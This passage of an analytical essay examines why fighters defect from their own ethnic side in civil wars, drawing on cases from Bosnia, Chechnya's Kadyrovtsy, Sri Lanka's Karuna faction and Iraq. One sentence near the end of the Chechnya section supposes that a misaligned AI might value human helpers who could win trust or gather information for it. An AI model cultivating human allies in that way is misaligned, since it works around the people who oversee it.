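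In this case, the group's own national leadership was the incumbent and the defectors were the rebels, which reverses the usual roles. It still fits Kalyvas's definition of ethnic defection, which does not require defectors to join a government.

Abdić had much to offer. He had run Agrokomerc, a food company in Velika Kladuša that employed more than 13,000 people at its peak, and he had won more votes than Izetbegović in the 1990 election for Bosnia's collective presidency. *War within a war* describes a small quasi-state with its own institutions and army, led by Abdić, who said he wanted to cooperate with Serbs and Croats on the basis of shared economic interests. According to The New York Review of Books, a Muslim militia leader named Huska Miljković had kept a statelet alive in the same region during the Second World War by dealing with every side, especially in trade.

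Fotini Christia used the case in *Following the Money* (2008) to show how economic incentives can divide an ethnic group even when everyone describes the wider war as ethnic. She argues that unity can break down where a charismatic local leader can guarantee his people's survival and give them access to economic rewards. Survival matters as much to her argument as money. For a villager choosing sides, Abdić both raised the pay and lowered the risk of punishment. He could do this because he was on friendly terms with the Serbs, who had the guns to shell the town.

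These men fought in earnest. *Cazinska krajina*, a study of how people there remember the war, estimates that nearly twice as many local Muslim fighters died in this conflict as died fighting Serbs in the area. Estimates of Abdić's army run up to 10,000 men, which seems high for a municipality that had about 53,000 people before the war. If the figure is right and most of the men were local, nearly one resident in five fought for him. Defection was highly concentrated, since 10,000 men would be only about 0.5 percent of all Bosnian Muslims.

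Some of those men probably had little choice, because opposing Abdić in his own territory was dangerous. A Croatian court later convicted him of war crimes against civilians and prisoners, including Muslims loyal to Sarajevo. But fear cannot be the whole explanation. When government troops overran the province in August 1994, more than 20,000 people fled with him into Serb-held territory, and voters in Velika Kladuša elected him mayor in 2016, long after he had lost the power to punish anyone.

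Scholars may also have missed similar cases. Kalyvas and Sambanis complain that most accounts of violence in the Bosnian war come from writers who mainly knew Sarajevo, and that human rights organisations went to the sites of mass killings. Neither would have been drawn to a town where Muslims and Serbs had quietly agreed not to fight.

### Telling the explanations apart

A single recruit could fit all of these accounts. The rebels might have killed his brother, his chief might have told him to enlist, he might need the wages, and he might join in the month the army arrived. The accounts still differ over which of these mattered most, and therefore over who is likely to join and when.

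Abdić's province is hard to explain with a simple theory that people obey whoever controls the place where they live. When government troops took Velika Kladuša, a large part of the population left with the losing leader instead of coming to terms with the winner. One could reply, with some force, that Abdić had been in control until then and that people expected reprisals. But this reply shows how easily the theory becomes circular. If a researcher judges who controls a place by whom its residents obey, obedience will always follow control. Testing the theory requires a measure of control that is taken before anyone enlists and does not depend on what residents do, such as where troops were stationed.

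Researchers could test whether control drives defection by studying places where control changed for reasons unrelated to local opinion. Iraq's war with Iran is promising because Baghdad moved soldiers out of the Kurdish provinces to fight in it. If control drives defection, enlistment in Baghdad's militias should have fallen first in the districts the soldiers left. If tribal feuds drive it, enlistment should have followed the feuds and changed little when the soldiers left. Baghdad registered its militiamen by tribe, so a researcher might be able to check this, but the comparison would also have to include the tribes that refused to enlist, which the registers presumably omit.

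If revenge is the main motive for enlisting, recruits should come disproportionately from families that lost someone to the rebels, and they should stay when their wages stop. Men who joined for money should come from poorer households and leave once they are no longer paid. Neither motive would easily explain Abdić's followers if they stayed out of personal attachment to him.

Voller and Staniland disagree about the government's role. In Staniland's theory of fratricidal flipping, rebels join the state because rival rebels are killing them, and the government mainly offers refuge. Voller accepts that governments struggle to attract defectors without such infighting, but he thinks they also deliberately make it worse. The timing of the killings could help settle the disagreement. It would favour Staniland if they usually began before the government first approached the rebels, and Voller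 if they began only after the government had armed one side.

Iraqi Kurdistan also offers evidence on whether defection is permanent. Voller argues that governments use militias to make defection last, ideally until defectors can no longer return, and the chiefs' letter of 1971 shows how trapped some of them felt. Yet after Baghdad's forces withdrew in 1991, the new Kurdish authorities disbanded the militias in their territory and made peace with the militia leaders, despite two decades of burned villages. By 2002, Baghdad had only a few militia battalions left, on the edge of the Kurdish region next to land that its own army held.

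## How did Moscow turn Chechen rebels into its own force?

Moscow took a bigger risk in Chechnya than Baghdad did with its Kurdish battalions, because most of the men in the main Chechen militia it backed were former rebels. Few of them seem to have rejoined the insurgency. By about 2005, they and other pro-Moscow Chechens had replaced Russian troops as the main force fighting it.

### From mufti to Moscow's ally

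Chechnya is a mostly Muslim republic in the North Caucasus, in southern Russia. It had been independent in practice for three years when the Russian army invaded in 1994. The war killed tens of thousands of people, most of them Chechen civilians, and the army withdrew in 1996. Akhmad Kadyrov, a cleric from the Sufi tradition that most Chechens follow, fought on the separatist side and declared a jihad against Russia. He became the separatists' mufti, the republic's highest religious official.

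The separatists split after the Russians left. Several wartime commanders refused to obey President Aslan Maskhadov. The commander Shamil Basayev and his Salafi jihadist followers wanted an Islamic theocracy across the North Caucasus and called Maskhadov's secular government godless. Clashes between the two camps peaked in 1998 and 1999. Kadyrov stubbornly opposed the Salafis, and in May 1999 an attempt to assassinate him killed five of his bodyguards, including three of his nephews.

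That August, Basayev led fighters into neighbouring Dagestan to start a rebellion, and Russian and Dagestani forces drove them out in less than a month. In September, apartment bombings in Russian cities killed about 300 people. The Russian government used both events to justify sending the army back into Chechnya. Kadyrov then broke with the separatist leadership and gave up Gudermes, Chechnya's second-largest city, without a fight, saying he wanted to save the Chechen people from annihilation. His son Ramzan changed sides with him. According to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Рамзан Кадыров* (2026), Ramzan later said he had carried a gun for "his people" in the first war, when he was young and foolish.

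In June 2000 Moscow put Akhmad Kadyrov in charge of Chechnya. President Vladimir Putin said openly that he valued Kadyrov's contacts with those still resisting.

The separatists appear to have been fighting each other before Moscow recruited Kadyrov, as Staniland's theory of fratricidal flipping predicts. Some Chechens who had never joined either camp were also receptive to Kadyrov. According to a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), many Chechens were disillusioned with full secession after two bitter periods of self-rule, and Moscow exploited this with some success. But this disillusionment did not make them like the Russian army, which soon gave them new reasons to fight it.

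### Building the Kadyrovtsy

Russian troops took Grozny, the capital, in early 2000 and the rest of the republic later that year. The insurgents retreated to the southern mountains and turned to guerrilla warfare. The army had few Chechen informers, so it shelled villages it suspected of helping the insurgents and carried out sweeps known as *zachistki*, in which soldiers sealed off a village and searched it for rebels. Almost any man between 16 and 60 was a suspect. Human Rights Watch's *Swept Under* (2002) collected testimony about torture, extortion and looting during the 2001 sweeps, and concluded that the sweeps had eroded what little trust civilians still had in Russian troops.

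In *Defected and loyal*, Emil Souleimanov, Huseyn Aliyev and Jean-François Ratelle estimate that this violence drove thousands of Chechens to join the insurgency to avenge their relatives, and led thousands more to help it. A Russian general who served in Chechnya in 2004 said the troops were so busy protecting themselves that they almost never met the guerrillas.

Kadyrov built a Chechen force that could find the rebels. Its members, known as Kadyrovtsy, or Kadyrov's men, began as his bodyguards. His son Ramzan was responsible for his security from 2000. For some years the units had no clear legal status. From 2003 the authorities gradually absorbed them into Chechnya's Interior Ministry.

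Most of the Kadyrovtsy were former insurgents. In 2001 Russia's deputy prosecutor, General Vladimir Kolesnikov, estimated that ex-rebels made up 60 percent of the Interior Ministry's men in Grozny and as much as 80 percent in some districts. His figures cover the ministry's police, not all of whom were Kadyrovtsy, and he gave them while complaining that nobody had vetted the recruits. The interior minister also noticed the former rebels when he inspected the Kadyrovtsy in 2000, remarking that everybody was there except Basayev and Khattab, a jihadist commander from the Arab world.

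The total number of defectors is less certain. In remarks published by Good Authority (2010), the political scientist Jason Lyall put it at some 20,000 men. But JAMnews' *Chechnya's recruitment machine* cites Ramzan Kadyrov's figure of only 4,800 security personnel in Chechnya in 2003, and it puts the total at 16,000 to 18,000 at the start of 2022. Lyall's figure can be right only if it counts everyone who changed sides over a decade, including men who had since died or left. The 4,800 were roughly one in 200 of the republic's million or so people, so even if all of them had been rebels, most Chechens would have taken no part in the defections.

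### Offers and threats

A recruit got wages in a ruined republic with hardly any jobs. Joining also helped keep him safe from the Russian army, which may have mattered more. Moscow had declared amnesties for rebels who gave up, but Russian forces kept seizing dozens of former insurgents every month. A rebel who surrendered could therefore be safer joining Kadyrov's force than going home.

Some recruits needed no persuading because they had quarrelled with the insurgents over religion or wanted revenge on them. Others followed their commanders. Kadyrov concentrated on rebel leaders he had served with. A leader who defected usually brought his fighters, many of them from his own clan, so persuading one leader could bring in dozens of men.

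If a leader refused, the Kadyrovtsy went after his family. They seized about 40 relatives of Magomed Khambiyev, Maskhadov's defence minister and closest associate, and threatened to kill them unless he gave himself up. Some estimates put the number of captives as high as 200. Khambiyev surrendered in March 2004 after negotiations that involved the elders of his clan. The Russian human rights organisation Memorial wrote that he had no other choice, since Chechens would have found it incomprehensible for a man to let his relatives die so that he could stay free. The Kadyrovtsy also took relatives of Maskhadov, including sisters in their late seventies, but he did not surrender. The Kadyrovtsy made similar threats against the families of ordinary fighters and carried some of them out.

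Threats to relatives can make people defect when pay and protection would not. In the earlier example, a villager with strong loyalties kept helping the rebels even under government control, because helping them scored 100 − 70 = +30 points and joining the militia scored 30 − 100 − 10 = −80. Now suppose the government will kill two of his relatives unless he defects, and he values each of their lives at 100 points. Helping the rebels falls to −170 and staying at home to −210, while joining stays at −80, so he joins, although he hates the idea as much as before.

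This weakens the objection that Kalyvas's account of control applies only to people with mild loyalties. A government willing to hold families hostage can also recruit people with strong loyalties. Khambiyev could have cared about Chechnya as much as Maskhadov did and still defected because he was less willing to let his relatives die for it.

### Keeping them from going back

A man who joins only to save his brother has a reason to leave once his brother is safe. Scholars use the term "double defection" when a defector returns to the side he first left. During the Iraqi army's offensive in Basra in March 2008, for example, around 1,000 militiamen, including some earlier defectors, went over to the Shi'a cleric Muqtada al-Sadr. Russian officers expected double defections in Chechnya too, and suspected Kadyrov's recruits of supplying their old comrades.

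Souleimanov, Aliyev and Ratelle wanted to know why so few did. They identified three practices that Kadyrov's side used between 2000 and 2005, and all three depended on family.

According to interviewees, the most common way to keep former rebels from switching back was to punish their relatives along with them. If a former rebel rejoined the insurgents, or just sent them food, medicine or information, the Kadyrovtsy might kill members of his family. His parents couldn't hide in the mountains for years, as he might have done alone. Families and former commanders therefore began to watch their own men. In one account of enlistment, a man who said that blood enemies and "Wahhabis" were hunting him could ask Ramzan Kadyrov for protection. If his story checked out, he could bring in three more people, usually relatives, and all four then had to obey orders. If he had lied, the Kadyrovtsy killed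 him and the three others.

The Kadyrovtsy also made each new defector kill a suspected insurgent, or an insurgent's relative or supporter. They called this "taking blood upon oneself". The defector killed during a raid or in a detention camp, and sometimes in his own village. His commanders usually forbade him to wear a mask. If he killed in a camp, where no neighbour could see it, they leaked his name to the victim's community.

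The last practice extended this to ordinary combat. When a former rebel killed an insurgent in the forest, Kadyrov's people told the dead man's family who had done it. Sometimes they announced it by giving the killer a medal, money or a flat. Many interviewees called such an honour the "kiss of death". Most armies fighting rebels hide such information to protect their soldiers.

These disclosures were dangerous because of the blood feud. Chechen custom obliges a victim's family to take revenge on the killer or his relatives, and they may do so many years later. A recruit who had killed a rebel could no longer go back to the rebels, since some of them were now obliged to kill him. His relatives were at risk too, which gave them a reason to support the Kadyrovtsy even if they had sympathised with the rebels.

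In practice, victims' families seldom took revenge on a killer while he served in the Kadyrovtsy, because they feared retaliation. The feud therefore posed little danger to a recruit as long as he stayed, but became deadly if he left. It would also have become deadly if Moscow had lost, so men who had once fought Russia came to depend on it keeping control of Chechnya.

Earlier in the war, blood feud had helped the insurgents. *Codes and Violence during the Chechen Wars* (ten Dam, 2021) reviews research by Souleimanov and Aliyev on how the insurgents benefited from Chechen codes of revenge, silence and hospitality. Revenge brought them recruits, including men who did not care about independence or thought it hopeless. Hospitality obliged even Chechens who opposed separatism to feed and shelter them. Once thousands of families had a son in the Kadyrovtsy, they followed the same codes to hide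 and avenge their own men, and refused to help the insurgents.

Ten Dam accepts much of this but thinks Souleimanov and Aliyev draw too sharp a line between Chechens who live by honour and Russians who do not. He also points out that pro-Moscow Chechens had fought the separatists before and during the first war, which Russia lost. So having Chechen allies who presumably lived by the same codes was not enough for Moscow to win.

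### How strong is the evidence on double defection?

Souleimanov and his co-authors interviewed 23 people between 2007 and 2014. Three had served in the Kadyrovtsy or the Chechen police, twelve were émigrés with first-hand experience, often as relatives of fighters, and the rest were scholars, journalists and human rights workers. The groups' accounts largely agreed. The researchers say the sample is not representative, which was almost unavoidable because talking could get a person's family killed.

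The interviews are good evidence that these practices were used, but weaker evidence that they worked. The claim that double defection was extremely rare comes from the same interviewees, and both sides had reasons to hide cases. The authorities would have looked foolish, and a man secretly feeding information to the rebels would have told no one. The claim that information was deliberately leaked after combat is the least certain. The paper argues that news of who killed whom in a remote forest could only have come from the Kadyrovtsy. But it also quotes a former member who said that information rarely gets lost in so small a country, so some names may have come out without anyone planning it.

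A simpler explanation for why few men went back is that the insurgents were losing. Russia had around 80,000 troops in Chechnya supporting the Kadyrovtsy, and a double defector would have given up a salary to be hunted in the mountains. The authors cite the government's strength as one of two main reasons the practices succeeded, along with the clan structure of Chechen society. Separating fear from simple calculation would require comparing units that forced recruits to kill with units that did not, and nobody seems to have the records to do that.

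### Lyall's study of village sweeps

Defectors' usefulness to their new side is easier to measure than their loyalty to it. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian soldiers alone carried out some sweeps of Chechen villages, and pro-Russian Chechens alone carried out others. Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents*, used this difference to test whether later insurgent attacks depended on who had carried out the sweep.

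The soldiers searched houses, checked papers, and detained suspects, killed them or forced them to leave. The best-known Chechen units that did this were two special battalions, Vostok and Zapad. Their sweeps typically involved several hundred soldiers and lasted three to five days.

Lyall compared Chechen-only sweeps with similar Russian-only ones, a method called matching. Comparing all the sweeps would have been misleading, because commanders might have sent Chechens to places where the rebels were already weak. Chechen units also did more of the sweeping later in the war, when the insurgency was fading, so attacks might have fallen after their operations anyway. If two villages were alike before the sweeps and differ afterwards, the identity of the soldiers becomes a more plausible reason. But matching can only account for recorded differences. If Chechen commanders chose villages where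 they had already struck a private deal with the local rebels, their sweeps would look more effective than they were.

Lyall found that attacks rose by 7 percent after Russian sweeps and fell by about 40 percent after Chechen sweeps relative to similar Russian ones. If a group of villages had suffered 100 attacks before a sweep, it would suffer 107 after a Russian one. After a Chechen one, it would suffer about 64 if the 40 percent is a share of the Russian result, or 67 if it is the gap between the two changes. Either way, Chechen soldiers cut attacks by roughly a third, while Russian soldiers had no effect or made matters slightly worse.

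Insurgents also struck back much sooner after Russian sweeps than after Chechen ones, which supports the same conclusion. This timing is a useful check because an error in counting attacks would not necessarily affect the measured delay before the next one.

Lyall considered two other explanations for the result. Insurgents might have held back because the soldiers were fellow Chechens, or the Chechen units might just have used different tactics, which Russians could have copied. He judged both hard to reconcile with the evidence.

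An earlier study by Lyall (2009) found 24 percent fewer insurgent attacks from Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled than from similar villages that had not been shelled. Souleimanov and his co-authors, like most writers on the war, hold that random violence helped the insurgents. Both could be true if people who lost relatives to shelling joined the rebels and fought somewhere else. Still, not every drop in attacks is a sign that soldiers had found the right men, because frightened or emptied villages also produce fewer attacks.

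### Ethnic ties or rebel experience?

Lyall's explanation is a "coethnicity advantage", though he describes the evidence for it as tentative. Chechen soldiers belonged to the same dense networks of family and acquaintance as the villagers, so they could find out who the insurgents were and make threats that people believed. These threats typically included the kidnapping and torture of relatives. A Russian officer who warned a family to bring in its son might not know which family he was talking to and would probably leave Chechnya in a few months, while a Chechen officer knew the son's cousins and would still be there the next year.

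He adds that a second mechanism may be at work, because many of these soldiers had been insurgents. A former rebel knows the hideouts, the supply routes and the faces of the men he fought beside. He learned these by serving with them, so in principle a man of any ethnicity could know them too. An Arab volunteer who left the insurgency could have led Russian troops to a camp without being related to anyone in Chechnya. A Chechen policeman who had never been a rebel could have told them whose cousin had joined the rebels in the forest, but probably not where to search for him.

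Most of the Kadyrovtsy had both advantages, so it is harder to tell from their record which one mattered. Comparing the two battalions is a better test. Vostok's commander, Sulim Yamadayev, had fought against Russia in the first war, and many of his men were former rebels. Zapad's commander, Said-Magomed Kakiyev, had opposed the separatists since before that war and recruited mostly people who had done the same. If family ties and local knowledge made the difference, Zapad's sweeps should have reduced attacks about as much as Vostok's. If rebel experience made the difference, Zapad's sweeps should have reduced them less. Russia lost the first war, when it had Chechen allies but few former rebels. That slightly favours the second explanation, although Moscow also had fewer Chechen allies then and protected them badly.

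The difference mattered little to Moscow, which got both kinds of knowledge from the same recruits, but it matters more for the argument about ethnic loyalty. Kaufmann expected ethnic ties to keep people on their own side in wartime. In Chechnya the ties were real, and they were a large part of why defectors were worth recruiting. The insurgents had survived because neighbours knew them and would not talk to Russians. Someone from inside those networks could use the same familiarity to hunt the insurgents and threaten their mothers. When a community is close-knit, outsiders struggle to get in, so they gain a great deal from each insider who defects. A misaligned AI might value human helpers for a similar reason, if they could win trust or learn things that it could not.

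Moscow's gains had drawbacks. After suicide bombers attacked the Moscow metro in 2010, Lyall warned that the militias' brutality was sending the insurgents a trickle of new recruits each summer, and that the surviving rebels had moved into Ingushetia and Dagestan. By then Chechnya was among the least violent republics in the region, partly because some of the violence had moved across the border. He thought a war of secession had become a quieter but still deadly struggle among Chechens.

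### The Kadyrovtsy after the insurgency

A bomb killed Akhmad Kadyrov at a Grozny stadium on 9 May 2004. The next day, Moscow made his son Ramzan first deputy prime minister of Chechnya, and Ramzan has led the republic since 2007. The force Akhmad founded survived his death, which suggests that its members were tied to more than one man.

Since 2022 Moscow has also used Chechen units in its full-scale war against Ukraine. According to Kadyrov, Chechnya's security forces had grown to 36,243 people about three years into the war, roughly double their strength at its start. Memorial sees this as the growth of a personal army. A source in the Federal Security Service's Chechen office told JAMnews that Kadyrov was trapped by his image as Putin's chief foot soldier, and kept creating units while trying to keep his most loyal men away from the front. Civilians went instead, at first for high pay.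 In *Ramzan Kadyrov*, Ratelle and Iliyasov (2023) analysed his Telegram posts and found that he used both Russia's successes and its failures in Ukraine for his own political advantage.

Other Chechens fight for Ukraine. Exiles formed two volunteer battalions after Russia first attacked in 2014, naming one after Dzhokhar Dudayev, the first separatist president, and the other after Sheikh Mansur, who led resistance to Russia in the eighteenth century. Another battalion, linked to the separatist government in exile, formed in 2022. That October, Ukraine's parliament declared Chechnya temporarily occupied by Russia. Under Kalyvas's definition, these volunteers are not ethnic defectors, because Ukraine does not oppose Chechen independence, but the Kadyrovtsy who fight against them still are.

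A reluctant Kadyrovets in Ukraine can surrender to a strong enemy army, which he couldn't do in 2004, but there has been no mass crossing to the Ukrainian side. His family is still in Chechnya, where Human Rights Watch accuses the authorities of systematically persecuting critics and their relatives, according to Fakti.bg's *Рамзан Кадиров на 50* (2026). The old threat to relatives may still work, but outsiders can't easily tell because very little information gets out of the republic, according to the Danish Immigration Service and Swedish Migration Agency's *Russia*, on the recruitment of Chechens for the war.

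Kadyrov's formal position in late 2026 is very strong. The Chechen election commission credited him with 99.85 percent of the vote in September. On 3 October, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Russie : Poutine élève Ramzan Kadyrov au rang de général d'armée* (2026), Putin promoted him to general of the army. That is in practice the highest rank, since no officer has become a marshal since 1997.

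However, iDNES.cz's *Putin povýšil Kadyrova na armádního generála. Má tak nejvyšší hodnost v zemi* cites claims that Kadyrov has almost lost the ability to move, that his influence in Moscow has declined, and that the Kremlin has already picked a successor. The claim about a successor comes from unnamed sources, and all three are hard to confirm. The rumours are common enough that analysts have begun to plan for his departure. The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *The Chechen Choice*, published in August 2026, assesses who might follow him.

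A change of leader would test the loyalty of the Kadyrovtsy more severely than the insurgents did. *Kadyrov's Chechnya*, published by the CACI Analyst, argues that the arrangement depends on Moscow's continued patronage. The killings that tied recruits to the Kadyrovs also left many families waiting to take revenge. *Frankenstein in Grozny* estimates that thousands of Chechens are in a "postponed blood feud" with Ramzan, his clan and his men. If a new leader or a weaker Russia stopped protecting those men, they would have good reason to seek protection elsewhere.

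## Why did the Karuna faction turn on the Tamil Tigers?

Staniland's theory is that rebels join the state because other rebels are killing them, so the killing has to start before they switch sides. The order is partly unclear in Chechnya, because outsiders don't know when Kadyrov first talked to Moscow. The theory is easier to check in Sri Lanka, where a commander called Karuna broke with the Tamil Tigers in 2004 and witnesses can date most of the steps to the day.

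The Tigers, formally the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, fought Sri Lanka's government in Colombo, which was dominated by politicians from the Sinhalese majority. They wanted a separate state for the Tamil minority in the north and east of the island. Velupillai Prabhakaran led the Tigers from the Vanni, the northern mainland, and did not tolerate rivals. In 1993 he had his former deputy, Mahathaya, arrested for treason and later executed.

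### Karuna's command

The journalist D.B.S. Jeyaraj described Karuna's career in the Daily Mirror article *“Col” Karuna’s Eastern Tiger revolt against LTTE 20 years ago*. Karuna, whose real name is Vinayagamoorthy Muralitharan, came from Batticaloa district in the east. He left school to join the Tigers after the anti-Tamil violence of July 1983, and for a time he was one of Prabhakaran's bodyguards. In 1987 the Tigers began choosing each district's leader from that district. Two more senior easterners had already died, so Karuna took over Batticaloa at about 21. He soon took charge of neighbouring Amparai as well, and ran both districts for 17 years.

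When the army pushed deep into the Vanni in the late 1990s and came close to surrounding Prabhakaran's hideout, Karuna brought his eastern fighters north and helped reverse the advance. In return, Prabhakaran let him run the east almost as he liked. Karuna set up his own brigades, an artillery unit and an officers' college. On the Tigers' annual day of remembrance, he lit a flame at the same moment as Prabhakaran and gave his own speech.

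A Norwegian-brokered ceasefire in February 2002 made this arrangement harder to maintain. Travel between the Vanni and the east had been difficult, but now leaders from the north could visit, and they sent Prabhakaran unfavorable reports. He summoned Karuna several times to explain himself, but Karuna stayed away because he feared Pottu Amman, the Tigers' head of intelligence.

### The revolt of March 2004

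On 2 March 2004 Prabhakaran arranged a helicopter to collect his two eastern commanders. Paduman, who ran the Trincomalee district, got in, but Karuna did not. The next day Karuna called 125 to 150 senior eastern Tigers to a meeting and told them the east would run its own affairs.

Karuna had numbers to support his complaint. No easterner headed any of the Tigers' 32 departments, and only two easterners, Karuna and Paduman, sat on the 15-member central committee. Yet 4,543 eastern Tigers had died in the war, and 2,302 of them, just over half, had died fighting in the north.

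Almost everyone at the meeting seemed to agree with Karuna. Only Kausalyan, the Tigers' political chief in the east, openly disagreed, saying that disunity would end the armed struggle. Karuna swore at him and threatened to kill him if they met again. The others' silence after that threat is poor evidence of what they thought, and some of the most enthusiastic officers later went back to Prabhakaran.

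Karuna had not yet defected in Kalyvas's sense. He led one Tamil faction in a quarrel with another, and he told the Scandinavian ceasefire monitors that he wanted a separate truce with Colombo, which would have left him armed and independent of both sides. He also offered to keep to the existing ceasefire in the meantime, according to a second column in the series, the Daily Mirror's *Fratricidal conflict between LTTE and Karuna Eastern Tigers*.

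The Tigers blocked a truce between Karuna and the government by threatening to leave their own ceasefire if the government recognised him. The government had staked a lot on the peace process, so it did nothing, and Karuna faced Prabhakaran's army alone.

### Five days in April

The Tigers declared war on Karuna on 25 March. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2004), a Trotskyist outlet hostile to both factions, the Tigers called anyone who supported him a traitor to the Tamil cause. On 30 March gunmen shot dead Rajan Sathyamoorthy, a parliamentary candidate in Batticaloa who had backed Karuna.

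Estimates of the size of Karuna's force agree fairly well. Human Rights Watch put it at several thousand, and StrategyPage's *Sri Lanka* (2004), a less reliable source, put it at about 5,000. Jeyaraj put it at 5,700 in a Daily Mirror column (2024), but said that about 2,000 of these fighters were young and inexperienced, and that most of the 2,000 had joined, or been forced to join, since the ceasefire and had never seen a battle.

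Karuna placed most of his force behind the Verugal River, the northern boundary of his territory. Early on 9 April, about 16 of Prabhakaran's fighters crossed it. According to a diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, Sri Lankan police told the American embassy that this crossing was a feint and that an estimated 200 more fighters then landed from the sea about eight kilometres to the south. The police figures cover only the first hours of the attack, so they do not show that so small a force defeated Karuna's 5,700 fighters.

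In 2004 Human Rights Watch interviewed children who had been in the battle. Indra, sixteen, said the attackers surrounded her camp at midnight and most of the children they attacked died, although she saw only about ten bodies herself. Another girl saw about thirty soldiers from her unit killed. Other children never fought, because their commanders told them to run. Karuna told his guards that they should all stick together, then disappeared, and by night the guards were walking home.

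Nobody knows how many people died. The two factions admitted to ten deaths between them, and the military said 33, including civilians. Several villagers told Human Rights Watch that they had seen 40 to 50 bodies, and Jeyaraj writes that hundreds died over the whole revolt. The factions' figure is the hardest to believe, since the Tigers kept international observers out while people burned or buried bodies. One villager refused to help, telling the Tigers that they had shot these people and could bury them themselves.

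Meanwhile, parents had been going to both factions' camps to demand their children back. At one of Karuna's camps, officers ordered the children to fire their weapons to drive the parents off, and the officers also fired around the parents. The parents smuggled out about a hundred children in civilian clothes, and some parents had brought wigs to cover the girls' hair. One protester asked both sides why leaders who called themselves Tamil were killing Tamils.

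By 13 April most of the children had left Karuna's force. In its later report, Human Rights Watch described his sending some 2,000 child soldiers home as a dramatic gesture that made him popular locally. The earlier interviews suggest it was less generous than that, because many of the children fled from a collapsing army that had just been shooting at their parents. The figure of 2,000 may also be too high, since an army commander said that soldiers had seen as many as 2,000 people of all ages come out. He had counted 380 at one bridge on 8 April, the day before the main attack, and thought that three-quarters of them were children. If that proportion held everywhere, about 1,500 children came out by those routes.

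### Under the army's protection

Karuna fled with a small group of supporters. The Tigers then hunted down his loyalists, including his brother, according to the Daily Mirror's *Tiger vs. Tiger Tenth Anniversary of Revolt Led By Eastern LTTE Leader*. In July 2004 gunmen killed seven dissident Tigers and a soldier in a house outside Colombo. StrategyPage reported that the house appeared to be an army safe house and that Karuna had apparently been under army protection for three months. If so, the army took him in within days of his defeat.

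It did not admit this. The ceasefire was still formally in force, and Karuna asked to be included in it, which would have given him a seat at further peace talks. The Tigers refused and demanded that his men be disarmed under a clause on Tamil paramilitaries. Karuna replied that the clause did not apply to them, because they had been Tigers when the two sides signed. By now his group had named itself the Tamil Makkal Viduthalai Pulikal (TMVP), or Tamil People's Liberation Tigers, still claiming the Tigers' cause.

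At first, Karuna's men fought mostly by assassination. In February 2005 they shot Kausalyan, the officer who had stood up to him at the meeting, along with four others. On Christmas Eve that year, gunmen murdered Joseph Pararajasingham, a member of Parliament who supported the Tigers, at mass. Human Rights Watch linked that killing to people connected with pro-government Tamil groups.

Full-scale war resumed in July 2006, and the TMVP began to rebuild, partly by abducting boys and young men, as Karuna had done when he was a Tiger. In November 2006 Allan Rock, a United Nations adviser, said he had found credible evidence that some members of the security forces were supporting these abductions and sometimes taking part. In 2007 Human Rights Watch also accused the state of collusion. The government had therefore moved from sheltering a few fugitives to helping them conscript children. In December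 2008 the TMVP signed an agreement with the government and UNICEF to release its remaining child soldiers.

By 2007 the Tigers no longer held any territory in the east, and in May 2009 the army destroyed the rest of them in the north and killed Prabhakaran. Jeyaraj considers the TMVP's part in this decisive. Before the war ended, Human Rights Watch wrote that the Tigers had lost several thousand fighters, much of their influence in the east and one of their main sources of recruits through the split, and that it may have encouraged the army's leaders to think they could win. Most of that loss came from the split itself and would have hurt the Tigers even if Karuna's men had all gone home. The army also grew a great deal in those years, so it is hard to prove that the TMVP's part was decisive.

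Karuna and his deputy Pillayan both benefited from the alliance, though they fell out with each other. Pillayan took over the TMVP and became the first chief minister of the Eastern Province in 2008. Karuna spent part of that year in prison in Britain for entering the country on a diplomatic passport in a false name. He said the Sri Lankan government had arranged the passport. He entered Parliament in October 2008, and in March 2009 he joined the ruling party, according to Mapping Militants, and became a minister.

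### Fratricidal flipping

Staniland's theory starts from the fact that joining the government is an awful choice for a rebel. He has spent years fighting it, his neighbours will call him a traitor, and his old comrades will try to kill him. An essay at Good Authority makes the same argument and points out that a rebel who is tired of fighting has safer ways out, such as going home, informing in secret or making a quiet truce in his own area. The theory has to explain why he would instead fight his former comrades openly.

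A rebel turns to the government because his own comrades are already trying to kill him. Once rival factions have begun killing each other in earnest, he is not safe in the rebellion, or at home, because his rivals know where he lives. The government may be the only organisation strong enough to protect him. Anger matters too, since a man whose friends were killed by fellow rebels may come to hate those rebels more than he hates the army.

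Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a commander loses 100 points if he dies and 40 points in shame if he joins the government. While the other rebels leave him alone, he has a 10 percent chance of dying on either side. He expects to lose 10 points by staying and 50 by joining, so he stays. Now suppose a stronger faction sets out to kill him. His chance of dying rises to 80 percent if he stays, but only to 30 percent if he joins and the army protects him. He now expects to lose 80 points by staying and 70 by joining, so he joins, although he is as ashamed as before.

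If the army protects him badly and his chance of dying there is 70 percent, he loses 110 points by joining and is better off hiding. Killing among rebels therefore leads to defection only if the government is willing and able to keep the defectors alive.

Protecting a faction takes resources, so the government will want something in return. A faction that still has fighters and informers can offer their help. If its rivals have already wiped it out, the army gains little by guarding the survivors and may well abandon them. By this reasoning, defection is most likely when a faction is losing badly but still exists.

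The Good Authority essay considers two other explanations. Governments might win over moderates by conceding part of what they want, or split the rebels with bribes, blackmail and false rumours. But observers tend to identify moderates only after they have made a deal. Martin McGuinness of the IRA, for example, looked like a hardliner until he made peace. Splitting the rebels takes detailed knowledge of their quarrels, which governments often gain only after years of mistakes. The essay advised the Americans in Afghanistan to wait for rebels to fall out with each other and then offer guns, money and protection.

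### Iraq and Kashmir

Staniland developed the theory from the case of Sunni insurgents in Iraq. Nationalist groups and al-Qaeda in Iraq both fought the Americans after the 2003 invasion, but al-Qaeda increasingly killed tribal leaders and rival insurgents who would not obey it. In September 2006 Sheikh Abdul Sattar Abu Risha, whose father and brothers al-Qaeda had killed, formed an alliance of tribes in Anbar province to fight al-Qaeda alongside the Americans. Over the next year many fighters from two large insurgent groups, the Islamic Army and the 1920 Revolution Brigades, also joined the Americans against al-Qaeda. The Americans organised these fighters into the Sons of Iraq, who numbered about 100,000 at their peak in 2008 and earned about $300 a month each.

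An earlier episode supports the point about protection. In 2005 the Albu Mahal tribe fought al-Qaeda near the Syrian border and asked for American help. It got little, and al-Qaeda drove the tribe's fighters out of the town of al-Qaim. They returned only when American marines moved in later that year. The tribe had the same reason to defect throughout, but it could defect and survive only once the marines were there.

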